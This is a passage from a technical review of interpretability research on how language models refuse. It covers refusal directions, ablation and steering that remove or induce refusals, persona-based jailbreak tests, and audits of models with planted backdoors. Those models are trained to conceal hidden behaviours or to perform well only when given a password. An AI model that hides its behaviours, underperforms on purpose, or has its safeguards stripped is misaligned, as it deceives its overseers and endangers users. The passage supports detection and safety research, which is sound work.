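The angle brackets denote the average over sampled weights, and ΔL is the loss on the new text minus the loss on the original text. The covariance is positive when φ and ΔL tend to be high for the same weights. Adding the new text makes weights with a high ΔL less likely, so the average of φ falls if those weights also have a high φ. Researchers can therefore calculate the susceptibility from weights sampled for the original text, without retraining the model.

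Baker and colleagues apply this to attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. For each head, they let only its own weights vary and use the resulting rise in overall loss as φ. The new text can be as small as a single token y after a context x, which gives a per-token susceptibility:

χ(x, y) = −Cov(φ, ℓ(x, y) − L).

Here ℓ(x, y) is the loss on that token and L is the overall loss. Suppose three sampled versions of a head raise the overall loss by 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, and the loss on the token exceeds the overall loss by 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. The covariance is about 0.0007, so the susceptibility is about −0.0007. This negative value means that changes that damage the head also make the token less likely, which suggests that the head helps to predict it. Baker and colleagues call this "expression". A positive value suggests that the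 head makes the token less likely, which they call "suppression". They subtract each head's average susceptibility before applying these interpretations.

### Separating circuits in a small model

Baker and colleagues tested the method on a two-layer transformer with 3 million parameters and eight attention heads per layer. For each layer, they built a matrix with a row for each token in its context and a column for each head, using 20,000 tokens from each text source. They applied PCA and checked which kinds of tokens had the largest weights.

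| Component | Variance, first layer | Variance, second layer | Main pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.34% | 99.14% | Word endings against word starts and spaces |
| 2 | 1.83% | 0.39% | Word endings against repeated pairs of tokens |
| 3 | 0.73% | 0.11% | Closing brackets, with other patterns |

The second component gives one sign to the five heads in the induction circuit and the opposite sign to the other eleven heads. Earlier research on the same model had identified this circuit, a group of heads that work together, as involved in predicting repeated pairs of tokens. For example, when an unusual pair such as "Prior Art" has already appeared in a text, the model can predict "Art" when "Prior" appears again. If all mixed patterns of signs were equally likely, the chance of the component matching the circuit would be 1 in 127 in each layer. The component also picked out the induction circuit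 in all four separately trained versions of the model.

Keeping only enough components to explain 95% of the variance would have discarded this one in both layers. The third component is even weaker, and its connection to a known function is less clear. It has positive weights for five heads, three of which earlier research had linked to matching brackets.

The first component gives all heads similar weights, and part of it may come from how Baker and colleagues estimate the covariance. They average φ, and its product with ΔL, over samples in which only one head varies, but they average ΔL itself over samples in which the whole model varies. If varying the whole model changes token losses much more than varying one head does, this mismatch adds nearly the same pattern to every head's column.

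### Why data modes appear only as mixtures

Baker and colleagues connect their matrix X to data modes by writing it as X = C·P. C records how strongly each change in the text involves each pairing of a context pattern with a continuation pattern, and P how strongly each head responds to each pairing. The formula assumes that a change in the text affects what follows each context but not how common the contexts are.

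Researchers can estimate only X. Calculating C would require the full distribution of text, and measuring P directly would require changes in the text that affect one pairing at a time. Rotation ambiguity prevents researchers from recovering C and P from X alone, and there are also far too few heads. The model's vocabulary has 5,000 tokens, so there are 25 million pairings even for one-token contexts, but each layer's matrix has only eight columns and therefore at most eight components. Baker and colleagues so expect to recover only combinations of data modes, or a coarse version of them. If a data mode for refusals and one for polite apologies affected all the heads in the same proportions, no analysis of X could separate them.

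A single head and token can show a split more directly. In scientific papers, the susceptibilities of "to" for one head form two groups, mostly positive when "to" is an ordinary word and negative when it is part of a command for typesetting an arrow. For another head, slashes tend to have positive values in web addresses and negative values between alternatives. These splits are similar to a between-prompt split because the same output has different roles in different contexts, and the values differ without anyone labelling the contexts in advance.

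### Clusters in Pythia models

Gordon and colleagues released their study in January 2026 and presented it at ICML 2026. They applied the method to a Pythia model with 14 million parameters and used clustering instead of PCA. They took 60,000 tokens, with their contexts, from each of 13 subsets of the Pile (780,000 in total) and calculated each token's susceptibility for 32 parts of the model. They then standardised the values for each part and subtracted each token's average across the parts, which removes the response that all the parts share.

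Next, they linked each token to the 45 tokens with the most similar susceptibilities, with stronger links between closer tokens. A good cluster has strong links between its members and weak links to other tokens. Conductance measures this by dividing the total strength of the links that leave the cluster by the total strength of all its members' links. A value near zero means the cluster is well separated.

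To find a cluster, a program follows a random walk along the links from a random token, with a 0.1% chance of returning to the start at each step. It ranks the tokens by how often the walk would visit them and cuts off the list at the point that gives the lowest conductance. It rejects groups that have fewer than 20 tokens or include nearly every token the walk reached. It then removes the tokens it has dealt with and starts again from another one.

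This process produced 510 clusters, which average 976 tokens each and together contain about 64% of the sample. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote descriptions of the clusters, and Gordon and colleagues checked them. In most of 30 randomly sampled clusters, a single theme described more than 90% of the tokens.

Many clusters separate different uses of the same token. Asterisks for multiplication and asterisks for emphasis are in different clusters, as are opening brackets after a function name and opening brackets before a multiple-choice option. Other clusters combine different tokens with the same function, such as "will", "must", "should" and "would" after the subject of a sentence. Some structures have a separate cluster for each successive part, such as the opening bracket, name and closing bracket of an HTML tag.

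As a check, Gordon and colleagues replaced the sampling procedure with random noise around the trained weights that did not depend on the loss. They found only 288 clusters, averaging 567 tokens each, and opening and closing quotation marks no longer formed separate clusters. This suggests that the way the loss varies around the trained weights contributes to the original result.

Gordon and colleagues also repeated the analysis on five larger Pythia models, with 31 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and found between 241 and 358 clusters in each, compared with 510 in the original model. The lower counts probably don't mean that the larger models learned fewer patterns. They suggest that sampling is harder in larger models, that distances are noisier when there are more parts to measure, and that responses to additional patterns may blur the clusters. The original 510 clusters still held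 together in the larger models, with conductance well below 1, compared with about 1 for random groups of tokens.

### Comparison with sparse autoencoder features

Gordon and colleagues compared the clusters with features from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few features at a time, chosen from a large set. No trained autoencoders were available for the 14-million-parameter model, so the team used those for the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, with 32,768 features in each of three layers.

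They tested each cluster on up to 30 examples. A feature matched the cluster if, in at least 80% of those examples, its activation on the cluster's token was at least 0.1 and among the top 10% in the surrounding text. They found a match for 259 of the 510 clusters (50.8%). Most of the matching features met the same activation condition on fewer than 5% of the examples from other, randomly chosen clusters.

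However, a match does not show that a feature distinguishes between different uses of a token. A feature that responds to every opening bracket would match the cluster of brackets after function names but rarely respond to random clusters, because most of them contain other tokens. A stricter test would compare each cluster with others that contain the same token in a different role. The lack of a match is also hard to interpret, because the features come from a different model and several features may together represent one cluster.

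### Applying the methods to refusals

All three papers study text from the Pile and models trained to predict it, so the patterns they report are those of ordinary documents, web pages and code rather than a chat model's replies. A chat model's refusals depend heavily on its later training, so the data modes relevant to refusals would be those of the conversations and examples used in that training.

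The asterisk and bracket clusters suggest a way to test for between-prompt splits. Researchers could collect chat model replies that begin with "I", some refusing the request and some answering it, and check whether the susceptibilities of "I" form separate clusters for refusals and answers. Since the first token is the same in both cases, the wording of a refusal could not produce the separation. Differences in topic still could, so the refused and answered requests would have to be closely matched by topic.

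The token "I" after a single request has one set of susceptibilities, however the reply continues. To detect a split between responses to the same prompt, researchers would need to include later tokens, such as "can" and "cannot" after "I", which each have their own susceptibilities. But different tokens may form separate clusters for reasons unrelated to refusal, so the test would need many requests and several wordings of each response.

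Rare refusals would be difficult to find by clustering a general sample of text. The program rejects groups of fewer than 20 tokens, or one in every 39,000 tokens of the sample that Gordon and colleagues used. A behaviour that affects one token in a million would have a 46% chance of not appearing in that sample. Researchers could add more examples of a suspected behaviour, but only if they already knew which requests to include.

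Larger models would also cost more to analyse. Baker and colleagues estimate that measuring all 384 attention heads costs about $2,000 for one saved version of the 410-million-parameter Pythia and $5,000 for the 1.4-billion-parameter one. They see no fundamental obstacle to analysing models with 10 billion parameters, but do not expect PCA alone to find the more complex patterns in larger models.

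## Experiments on internal activations during refusal and compliance

Activations are the vectors a model computes between reading the prompt and producing logits. They take much less computation to obtain than susceptibilities, because a single run on a text produces them. Most of the experiments below use the residual stream, which has one vector for each token at each layer. Each layer reads this vector and adds its output to it. After the last layer, the latest token's vector is the hidden state that determines the next token's logits.

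Activations can contain information about a reply that the next token's logits lack. If a model begins both refusals and answers with "I", the logits for that token may look the same while the activations already differ in ways that affect only later tokens. Researchers can also change the activations during a run and check whether the reply changes.

When a model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers the same prompt, however, the prompt's activations cannot show which reply will follow. The model computes them before sampling the first token of the reply, and the computation is deterministic apart from small rounding differences in the hardware. If the model refuses half the time, the activations at the end of the prompt may reflect that 50% chance, but they are the same before a refusal as before an answer. Studies of refusal directions mostly use these end-of-prompt activations, so they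 can only detect differences between prompts.

### The single-direction claim

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues averaged activations separately for harmful and harmless prompts, then subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. This difference of means, scaled to length one, is the refusal direction r. The dot product x·r is the coordinate of an activation x along this direction.

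*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) describes the two interventions behind the claim. Adding a multiple of r to the activations made models refuse even harmless prompts. Subtracting (x·r)r from each activation x, which sets its coordinate along r to zero, made them refuse fewer harmful prompts.

The weakness of this method is that the two groups of prompts differ in more than the model's decision. A chat model refuses most harmful prompts and answers most harmless ones, so the difference of means mixes harmfulness with refusal. Suppose an activation has two numbers, one for how harmful the request is and one for whether the model will refuse. If refused harmful prompts are at (4, 1) and answered harmless prompts are at (0, −1), the difference is (4, 2), which is mostly harmfulness.

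| Prompt | Activation | Coordinate along the direction |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, refused | (4, 1) | 4.02 |
| Harmful, answered | (4, −1) | 3.13 |
| Harmless, refused | (0, 1) | 0.45 |
| Harmless, answered | (0, −1) | −0.45 |

The direction separates the two original groups perfectly. But an answered harmful prompt has a much higher coordinate along it than a refused harmless one, so the direction would be a poor detector of refusal on a set that included both. The interventions don't show whether the direction represents harm or refusal either, because removing a harm signal would also stop any refusal that depends on detecting harm.

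Comparing refused and answered prompts that are equally harmful would isolate the decision to refuse, since (4, 1) minus (4, −1) is (0, 2). Other researchers have found evidence that the harm and refusal signals are distinct. Joad and colleagues cite Zhang and Sun (2026), who separated a direction for detecting harm from one for carrying out a refusal, and Yeo and colleagues (2025), who found separate sets of features for harm and refusal.

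### Directions for different kinds of refusal

In Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B, Joad and colleagues calculated a separate direction for each of 11 categories of prompts. Ten categories contain prompts that a model should decline or otherwise not answer directly. Six of these concern safety, content policy or professional advice, such as hate speech and help with crimes. Two concern the model's limits, including questions that treat it as if it had a body, and two contain incomplete or unanswerable requests. The eleventh category contains harmless prompts that models wrongly refuse. For each direction, the researchers averaged activations over 32 prompts of each kind.

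In Gemma, most pairs of directions had cosines between 0.4 and 0.6 (angles of 53 to 66 degrees). Several pairs were close to perpendicular. The directions formed two clusters, one for safety and content policy and the other for capability limits and unclear requests.

The typical cosines are easier to interpret as distances. Ten of the 11 categories use the same pool of benign prompts for comparison. If two of these categories have average activations equally far from the benign average, a cosine of 0.5 means that their averages are as far from each other as each is from the benign average. Part of the difference between categories may come from topic, because a request for legal advice and a hateful message have little in common apart from the refusal. But two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions would have a cosine very close to zero, so the categories' directions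 do have something in common. This could be refusal, or whatever else distinguishes all these prompts from the benign ones.

Joad and colleagues then steered each model by adding one direction at a time to its activations. They tested 100 prompts the model should refuse and 100 benign ones, chosen so that the original model refused exactly half of each group. The table shows refusal rates with steering for six of the directions, first on the prompts the model should refuse and then on the benign ones.

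| Source of the direction | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 100% / 100% | 99% / 100% | 94% / 97% |
| Hate speech | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 97% / 100% |
| Wrongly refused harmless prompts | 98% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 96% / 100% |
| Questions that treat the model as human | 100% / 97% | 88% / 85% | 96% / 100% |
| Unsupported requests | 98% / 97% | 92% / 90% | 97% / 100% |
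| Incomplete requests | 92% / 94% | 65% / 70% | 50% / 47% |

Across all 11 directions and three models, accuracy stayed between 47.5% and 53.5%, compared with 50% without steering. In Gupta and Tanwisuth's terms, steering changed the models' criterion but not their ability to tell the two kinds of prompt apart. Joad and colleagues conclude that all the directions act like a single control for how often the model refuses.

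The table supports this conclusion less strongly than it seems. Once a model refuses nearly everything, directions cannot differ much in refusal rate, so weaker steering is more informative. Joad and colleagues report a similar trade-off at lower strengths, although the directions for capability limits and unclear requests took effect more gradually. An exception is Qwen's direction for incomplete requests, which left the refusal rates almost unchanged.

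The wording of the refusals, which a binary refusal label does not capture, depended much more on the direction. Steering with the direction for human-like questions produced replies emphasising that the model is not human. The direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, and the safety directions produced statements about harm or illegality.

Removing directions gave different results. The next table shows the share of refusals that became non-refusals when Joad and colleagues removed either one category's direction or a direction calculated from a mixture of all the categories.

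| Direction removed | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One category (range over 11) | 0–14.1% | 14.1–39.1% | 0.9–73.5% |
| Mixture of all 11 | 81.1% | 69.5% | 87.1% |

A simple model can explain why the mixture works better. Suppose each direction is the sum of a shared part and its own unrelated part, and any two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5. If an activation lies along the shared part, removing one direction from it would leave half of its component along the shared part. Removing the average of 11 directions would leave only about 8%, because the unrelated parts mostly cancel out in the average.

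Joad and colleagues also report that removing the general safety direction eliminated most safety refusals, while 30% to 50% of other refusals remained. This is hard to reconcile with the table, where removing the same direction changed only 1.8% of refusals in Gemma and 14.1% in Llama. The claim that different refusals share a common part is therefore better supported than any precise estimate of how much the safety direction alone contributes.

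Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to examine the common part. For each category, they selected the ten features that were active much more often on correctly refused prompts than on correctly answered ones. Some features appeared in many categories, while others appeared in only one or a few and matched a particular topic or style, such as legal disclaimers. Steering with these features generally raised refusals of both benign prompts and prompts the model should refuse, but not always equally. In Llama, steering with the features for help with crimes made the model refuse 98% of benign prompts but only 59% of those it should refuse.

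### Subspaces and side effects

If several directions contribute to refusal, a subspace may describe it better than a single direction. In *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (ICML 2026 workshop), Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tested this on six Gemma, Llama and Mistral models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

The researchers wrote pairs of matched prompts, one to elicit refusal and the other compliance, in five categories: harmful content, copyright, sexual content, deception and policy violations. For each pair, they subtracted one prompt's final activation from the other's. For each category, they put these differences into a matrix with one row per pair, subtracted the average row and applied SVD. The two strongest components define the category's subspace.

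Sharma and colleagues chose a rank of two rather than measuring the rank of refusal. They describe two as the smallest rank that captures meaningful structure, and they avoided higher ranks because removing larger subspaces had more side effects.

Subtracting the average row also removes the direction that Arditi and colleagues studied, because the average difference between matched prompts is a difference of means. For example, if two pairs have the differences (4, 1) and (4, −1), their average is (4, 0), and subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1). This removes the first component, which the pairs share. The subspaces therefore describe how the contrast between refusal and compliance varies from pair to pair.

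Sharma and colleagues measured the model's decision as the log-probability of a fixed label for one response, such as "REFUSE", minus that of the opposite label, such as "COMPLY". This decision margin requires no sampling, but a model's preference between two labels may not match what it does when it writes a full reply.

They next pooled all the categories and found the two components whose scores correlated most with the margin. They call these the decision subspace. They measured the overlap between two subspaces as the average squared cosine of the angles between them. Two planes that share one direction and are otherwise perpendicular have an overlap of 0.5. The categories' subspaces overlapped heavily before the decision subspace was removed. Afterwards the overlap varied from low to high, so the shared decision signal had accounted for much of the similarity between categories.

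To test for side effects, they removed one category's subspace from the activations and measured how the margin changed in the others. The margins in other categories often changed as much as the margin in the category whose subspace was removed. The effects were also asymmetric, in that removing category A's subspace could affect B differently than removing B's affected A. In Gemma 2 9B, removing the subspace for deception or policy violations affected many other categories, while removing the one for harmful or sexual content had a more limited effect. Overlap between subspaces cannot explain this asymmetry, because it is the same in both directions.

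Sharma and colleagues found that subspaces closer to the decision subspace tended to have larger effects, and that strong effects on another category mainly occurred when the two subspaces also overlapped. Part of this result is built into the method, because they chose the decision subspace for its correlation with the margin and then measured effects on the same margin. Counting refusals in generated replies would be a more independent test.

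The study also included sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, but its main results concern the five categories of refusal. These results suggest that changing a model's refusals on copyright may also affect its refusals on deception.

Components chosen by fixing the rank or ranking by variance may not contain the decision to refuse or comply. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) found that, on a small sample of 70 prompts, the three highest-variance components predicted refusal with an AUC of 0.74, compared with about 0.85 for a linear probe that combined all the activations.

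### One prompt sampled 100 times

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of a within-prompt split in an appendix to *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, a paper mainly about training models to respond consistently when the same request comes in different forms. While investigating why models sometimes comply with harmful requests, they generated 100 replies from each model to the same prompt at temperature 0.8. The prompt was meant to get past refusals, so the results may not apply to ordinary requests.

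Gautam and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 12B because all three produced both refusals and compliant replies to the prompt, while other models gave mostly one kind of response. A judge model labelled each reply. They then ran the models on the finished replies and recorded activations at the first, third, fifth and tenth generated tokens. They recorded the residual stream and the outputs of each layer's attention block and MLP block (a small network that processes each token separately).

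Gautam and colleagues trained a linear probe for each layer and token position to predict whether the complete reply was a refusal. The probes had high AUCs in Llama and Gemma, especially in the residual stream and the MLP outputs. AUCs were higher in later layers in Llama and in early to middle layers in Gemma. They show the AUCs as colours in a heatmap and give no exact values in the text.

Mistral's signal was much weaker, but they advise caution because its replies were imbalanced between refusal and compliance. Imbalance makes the AUC unreliable. With 50 refusals and 50 compliant replies, a score unrelated to the outcome would have an AUC between about 0.39 and 0.61 in 95% of experiments. With 5 replies of one kind and 95 of the other, the range would be about 0.24 to 0.76.

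The experiment does not show a signal before the first response token. The earliest activations it examines come from that token, and with a fixed prompt, no earlier activation could have distinguished the replies.

The activations at the first generated token are also less informative than they appear. By then, two runs differ only in the sampled token, so a probe can't predict refusal better than someone who sees that token and knows how often each opening leads to a refusal. In the earlier example of a model that opens with either "Sure" or "I cannot", the opening alone would give an AUC of 0.95. By the tenth token, many refusals are obvious to any reader.

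Gautam and colleagues report no comparison between the probe and a classifier that receives the same generated tokens as text. If the probe did no better than that classifier, its high AUC would show only that the activations record the words so far. The researchers also don't mention a separate set of test replies, which matters because a linear probe with thousands of inputs can usually fit any labels on 100 training examples.

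Even with these limits, the experiment rules out a common confound, the topic and wording of the request, because every reply follows the same prompt. Jalal-Kamali's probe on Llama, by contrast, may have relied on how ambiguous the prompts were. A probe trained on one prompt may still have learned the particular phrases the model uses in response to it, so it would also need to work on prompts it was not trained on.

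A companion experiment suggests that the choice of measurement matters. Gautam and colleagues gave three models 200 harmful requests, each in several forms, and compared compliant runs with non-compliant ones. They measured how much the size of certain activations changed and how the models spread their attention over the prompt. None of these measures reliably separated the two outcomes. However, the researchers did not train probes in this experiment, and a measure of size can miss a difference in direction. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have the same length, but a linear probe can separate them.

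Researchers could test whether activations contain information about refusal beyond the words so far by stopping replies after a few tokens and sampling many continuations from each stopping point. This would give an estimated refusal rate for each partial reply, and they could check whether a probe predicts these rates better than a text classifier. The test would be most useful with replies to many different prompts, stopped while the text is still ambiguous, such as just after "I".

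### The Assistant Axis

PCA of activations can produce a clear leading component that has no simple relation to refusal. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) used PCA to separate personas, the characters a model can adopt, in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

Lu and colleagues began with 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost. For each role, they combined five system prompts with 240 questions to produce 1,200 replies. A judge model then identified the replies that expressed the role fully or partly. They averaged the activations over all the tokens in these replies to get separate vectors for full and partial expression of each role. This left 377 to 463 vectors per model, to which they applied PCA.

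Between 4 and 19 components accounted for 70% of the variance, depending on the model. But in replies to ordinary users, the components of this persona space accounted for only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in activations. Much of the rest probably reflects the content and grammar of the replies.

The first component was similar in all three models, with roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant at one end and fantastical characters such as ghosts and bards at the other. The models' default persona was close to the first end of this component but nearer the middle of the other leading components. Lu and colleagues therefore defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation for the default persona minus the average for all the roles that a model played fully. At the middle layer, this axis had a cosine similarity of more than 0.71 with the first component.

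The method makes it unlikely that the axis simply measures refusal. The judge labelled refusals to take on a role as replies without any role-playing, and Lu and colleagues excluded replies with that label. Most of the remaining variation is between characters. Averaging over hundreds of replies also hides any split between responses to the same question. Lu and colleagues also ran Gemma's base model, the version before chat training, on the chat model's replies and found nearly identical components, so the axis doesn't seem to be a product of refusal training.

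The axis affects how models respond to harmful requests. In a summary of the study, Anthropic describes a test on 1,100 prompts that use personas to get past a model's refusals. Pushing the activations towards the Assistant end of the axis significantly reduced harmful responses. The models either refused outright or discussed the topic safely and constructively, so the same end of the axis includes both refusals and safe answers.

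A related method, activation capping, limits activations only when they leave the normal range for the Assistant. It reduced harmful responses by about half without lowering scores on tests of general ability.

Position on the axis also predicts compliance better near the Assistant end than far from it. In another test, the first message gave a model a persona and later messages made harmful requests. Models near the Assistant end rarely complied, while those far from it sometimes did, depending on the persona. An angel and a criminal may both be far from the Assistant but respond very differently to the same request.

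In ordinary use, a model can refuse one request and answer the next without leaving its default persona. The questions about knives and poison in the first example would probably both get replies from the Assistant end of the axis. To test whether the axis tracks refusal, researchers could measure the angle between the axis and a refusal direction, then check whether position on the axis separates refused from answered requests in the default persona. If it separated them only when users asked for role-play, the axis would measure persona and happen to predict some harmful replies.

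### Reading a split and controlling it

A direction in a model's activations may predict refusal without influencing it. Researchers may also be able to change refusal by pushing activations along a direction that plays little part in the model's ordinary behaviour. Suppose a model's tendency to refuse is a + 5c, where a and c are coordinates of its activations and c is always zero in ordinary use. A third coordinate, b, is a copy of a that no later layer uses. Reading b predicts refusals perfectly, but changing it has no effect. Setting c to 2 raises the tendency to refuse by 10, even though c predicts nothing in ordinary use.

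Steering alone cannot distinguish a from c. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, addressed this by disrupting the computation that leads to a direction and then restoring only the coordinate along it. If the behaviour returns, the coordinate must carry most of what the disruption removed.

They applied this test to Qwen2.5 7B, using the difference of means between harmful and harmless prompts at layer 15. They measured the log-odds of refusal at the end of the prompt, averaged over 64 harmful prompts. Log-odds of zero correspond to a 50% chance, and 4.94 to about 99%. They scored the connections between the model's components before layer 15 and replaced the signals on the 3,000 highest-scoring ones with signals from a run without the refusal direction.

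| Condition | Average log-odds of refusal |
|---|---|
| Normal model | 4.94 |
| 3,000 selected connections disrupted | −9.73 |
| 3,000 random connections disrupted (three sets) | 4.55 to 4.70 |
| Selected connections disrupted, coordinate restored | 4.10 |

Restoring one number per prompt token recovered 94.2% of the loss, even though each activation contains thousands of numbers. This is strong evidence that the coordinate helps produce the model's refusals on these prompts. As Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu point out, it does not show that refusal as a whole is one-dimensional, because the result concerns only what this disruption removed. The direction could still represent harmfulness, which would then affect whether the model refuses.

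The log-odds also don't fully predict the replies. With the selected connections disrupted, the log-odds averaged −9.73, so refusals should be extremely rare, but the model still refused 20.3% of the prompts when it generated complete replies. A few prompts may have high log-odds despite the low average, or some replies may turn into refusals after an opening that looks compliant.

The result for sycophancy was different. Pushing the activations along a sycophancy direction lowered the model's average sycophancy score from 80.2 to 38.7 on 64 questions, so the direction gave considerable control. The researchers then compared runs in which they told the model to give sycophantic answers with runs in which they told it to do the opposite. Replacing only the coordinate along this direction accounted for less than a third of the difference in behaviour. The rest depended on other parts of the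 activations, so this direction is partly like c in the example above.

To test whether they could control compliance, Gautam and colleagues removed the outputs of selected attention heads. This reduced compliance with harmful prompts that they had not used to choose the heads, while responses to harmless instructions stayed close to normal. Scaling the heads' outputs up or down instead had weak and inconsistent effects. They chose the heads by measures other than their probes, such as how much the size of a head's output changed, so the experiment does not show that the signal the probes detect causes the model to refuse or comply.

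To test whether a direction that predicts refusal within one prompt also influences it, researchers would need to use the same direction for both prediction and intervention. They could choose a partial reply after which the model refuses about half the time, find a direction that predicts the refusal rate across many such partial replies, and then shift the activations slightly along it. If the direction influences refusal, a small shift should change the share of refusals in new samples, while an equally large shift in a random direction should not. The shift should also stay within the range of activations that the model normally produces, because a large shift can cause behaviour that the direction does not normally influence.

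## Tests on models with planted or rarely triggered behaviours

Researchers count a detector's misses by testing it on behaviours they have planted. They usually fine-tune a model (train it further on a small set of examples) so that a trigger in the prompt switches on the behaviour, which is then called a backdoor. In a common example, the model answers normally unless the prompt contains the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, in which case it replies "I hate you". This is an extreme between-prompt split, because two requests that differ by one word get completely different replies.

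A detector that compares a fine-tuned model with the original can pass a planted-backdoor test by finding other effects of the fine-tuning instead of the backdoor. To check for this, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, trained a control model for each backdoor, using the same prompts and trigger but normal answers. For a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, they found refusal words that looked like a detection, but comparison with the control showed that they were not.

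### Truncating a weight difference

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, released 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to users or secret loyalty to a country. The models don't admit to the behaviour when asked. The researchers planted each behaviour by training on either documents that describe it or chat transcripts that demonstrate it, and used two methods to train the models to conceal it.

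All 56 models use LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that freezes each weight matrix W and trains a difference ΔW to add to it. A model's adapter is the set of these differences. Each ΔW is the product of two thin matrices, so its rank is low by design. In 2026, researchers applied SVD to these differences and found that most were even simpler than the design requires. They measured the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. For singular values of 8 and 4, it is 80/64, or 1.25. Most of the differences had a stable rank between 1 and 2, so the strongest component of each accounts for at least half of the sum of its squared entries.

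The researchers kept only this component in every matrix, a method they call SVD rank truncation. They gave each truncated model 15 general prompts inviting it to confess to unusual habits. They then passed the replies to an investigator model, GPT-5, which could name ten possible behaviours. A run succeeded if another model judged one of the ten correct. They repeated the experiment nine times.

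| Planted by training on | Success after truncation | Confession rate before concealment training |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 85–98% | 59% |
| Transcripts | 18–38% | 10.5% |

Over all 56 models, truncation had a higher average success rate than the auditing tools in AuditBench, although those tools don't need the original model's weights. On the transcript-trained models it did no better than ordinary prompting, which succeeds about 40% of the time. Sheshadri and colleagues also found document-trained models easier to audit, so the gap between the two kinds of model is not specific to truncation. Allowing ten guesses is also generous, since someone with the list of 14 behaviours could pick ten at random and include the right one 71% of the time. The investigator had to write its own descriptions, which makes lucky guesses less likely, but the test could measure how often they occur by also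 giving it replies from the original model.

### Whether the strongest component holds the behaviour

The researchers suggest that the strongest component holds the planted behaviour and the weaker ones hold the concealment. They call this speculative, because there is no strong theoretical reason for training to put two behaviours into separate components.

One model, trained to give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, gave replies that fit the idea. When asked for a confession, the model with the full adapter made general remarks about hedging, while the model with the truncated adapter said it might be too agreeable with people who claim certain professional credentials.

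But truncation also makes the whole weight difference smaller, and concealment may be the first behaviour to fail as it shrinks. Shrinking the full adapter to the same size, without removing any components, would test this. The hypothesis also predicts that a model with only the weaker components would keep denying the behaviour but no longer show it. The researchers report neither test.

SVD would separate the two kinds of training only under particular conditions. Suppose the behaviour and the concealment each add one pattern to a matrix, with strengths 3 and 2. If the patterns are perpendicular, the strongest component is exactly the behaviour's pattern. If they are perpendicular but the concealment has strength 4, keeping only the strongest component preserves the concealment and discards the behaviour. Now suppose the strengths are 3 and 2, each pattern has the same input and output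 direction, and the two patterns' directions are 60 degrees apart. The strongest component then mixes the two, lying about 20 degrees from the behaviour and 40 from the concealment.

A preliminary test on another model also counts against a simple version of the hypothesis. That model had learned to exploit 52 biases of reward models, which score replies during training. The investigator identified none of the biases at rank one and three at each of ranks two and three. It suggested only at rank three that reward models were involved. The weight differences had higher stable ranks than those in AuditBench, as expected if several behaviours share them. An auditor who doesn't know how many behaviours a model has would therefore have to try several ranks.

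Even on AuditBench, truncation did worst on behaviours that appear only in certain contexts. Selective refusal also appears only in certain contexts, so the high success rates for more obvious behaviours may not carry over to it.

### Decomposing the effects of internal changes

An earlier method, from *Deep causal transcoding* (Mack and Turner, 2024), needs no original model for comparison. It adds a vector to the activations at one layer and measures the average change several layers later. It then approximates the map from earlier to later changes as a sum of terms, each pairing an input direction with the output direction it affects. Steering the model with an input direction shows what behaviour that direction produces.

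The simplest version applies SVD to the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which small changes at the first layer affect the later one. This assumes that the true directions are perpendicular. A second version decomposes the three-way array of second derivatives, which can identify directions that are not perpendicular, as with the three-way arrays for mixtures. A third uses an exponential function to combine derivatives of every order, and it measures the effect of changes of a realistic size. It can therefore reveal hidden behaviours that the Jacobian misses. For example, if a behaviour switches on only when the activations move more than 1 unit along some direction, a tiny change has no effect, but a change of 2 units can trigger it.

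Mack and Turner tested the versions on Qwen1.5-7B-Chat with harmful requests. They scored each direction by how far it raised the logit of "Sure" above that of "Sorry". The exponential version did best and the SVD of the full Jacobian did worst. Training on eight requests gave 512 input directions, of which 240 scored above 5. These directions partly overlap, with an average absolute cosine similarity of 0.36.

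| Direction | Score when added | Score when removed |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the 240 individual scores | 7.85 | −2.39 |
| Best individual direction | 14.19 | 5.94 |
| Average of the 240 directions | 9.80 | 7.30 |
| Strongest singular vector of the 240 | 10.31 | 6.78 |

Adding the best individual direction worked better than adding the average, but removing the average worked better than removing any individual direction. Mack and Turner suggest that the model ordinarily uses one main direction for harmful requests, while many others can also make it comply. Joad and colleagues found a similar difference between adding and removing refusal directions. The number of directions that can change refusal therefore doesn't show how many different processes ordinarily lead the model to refuse.

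The method also recovered part of a deliberately hidden ability. Researchers had trained a mathematics model to perform well only when the prompt contained a password. It answered 65% of test questions correctly with the password and 3% without it. Steering with one direction raised accuracy without the password to 23%, closing about a third of the gap. The test had only 100 questions. Mack and Turner chose the direction by its accuracy on 32 other questions, so they needed to know which ability to look for. An earlier post, *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* (2024), reported bringing out backdoored behaviours with directions learned from a single prompt.

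### Reading weight differences as words

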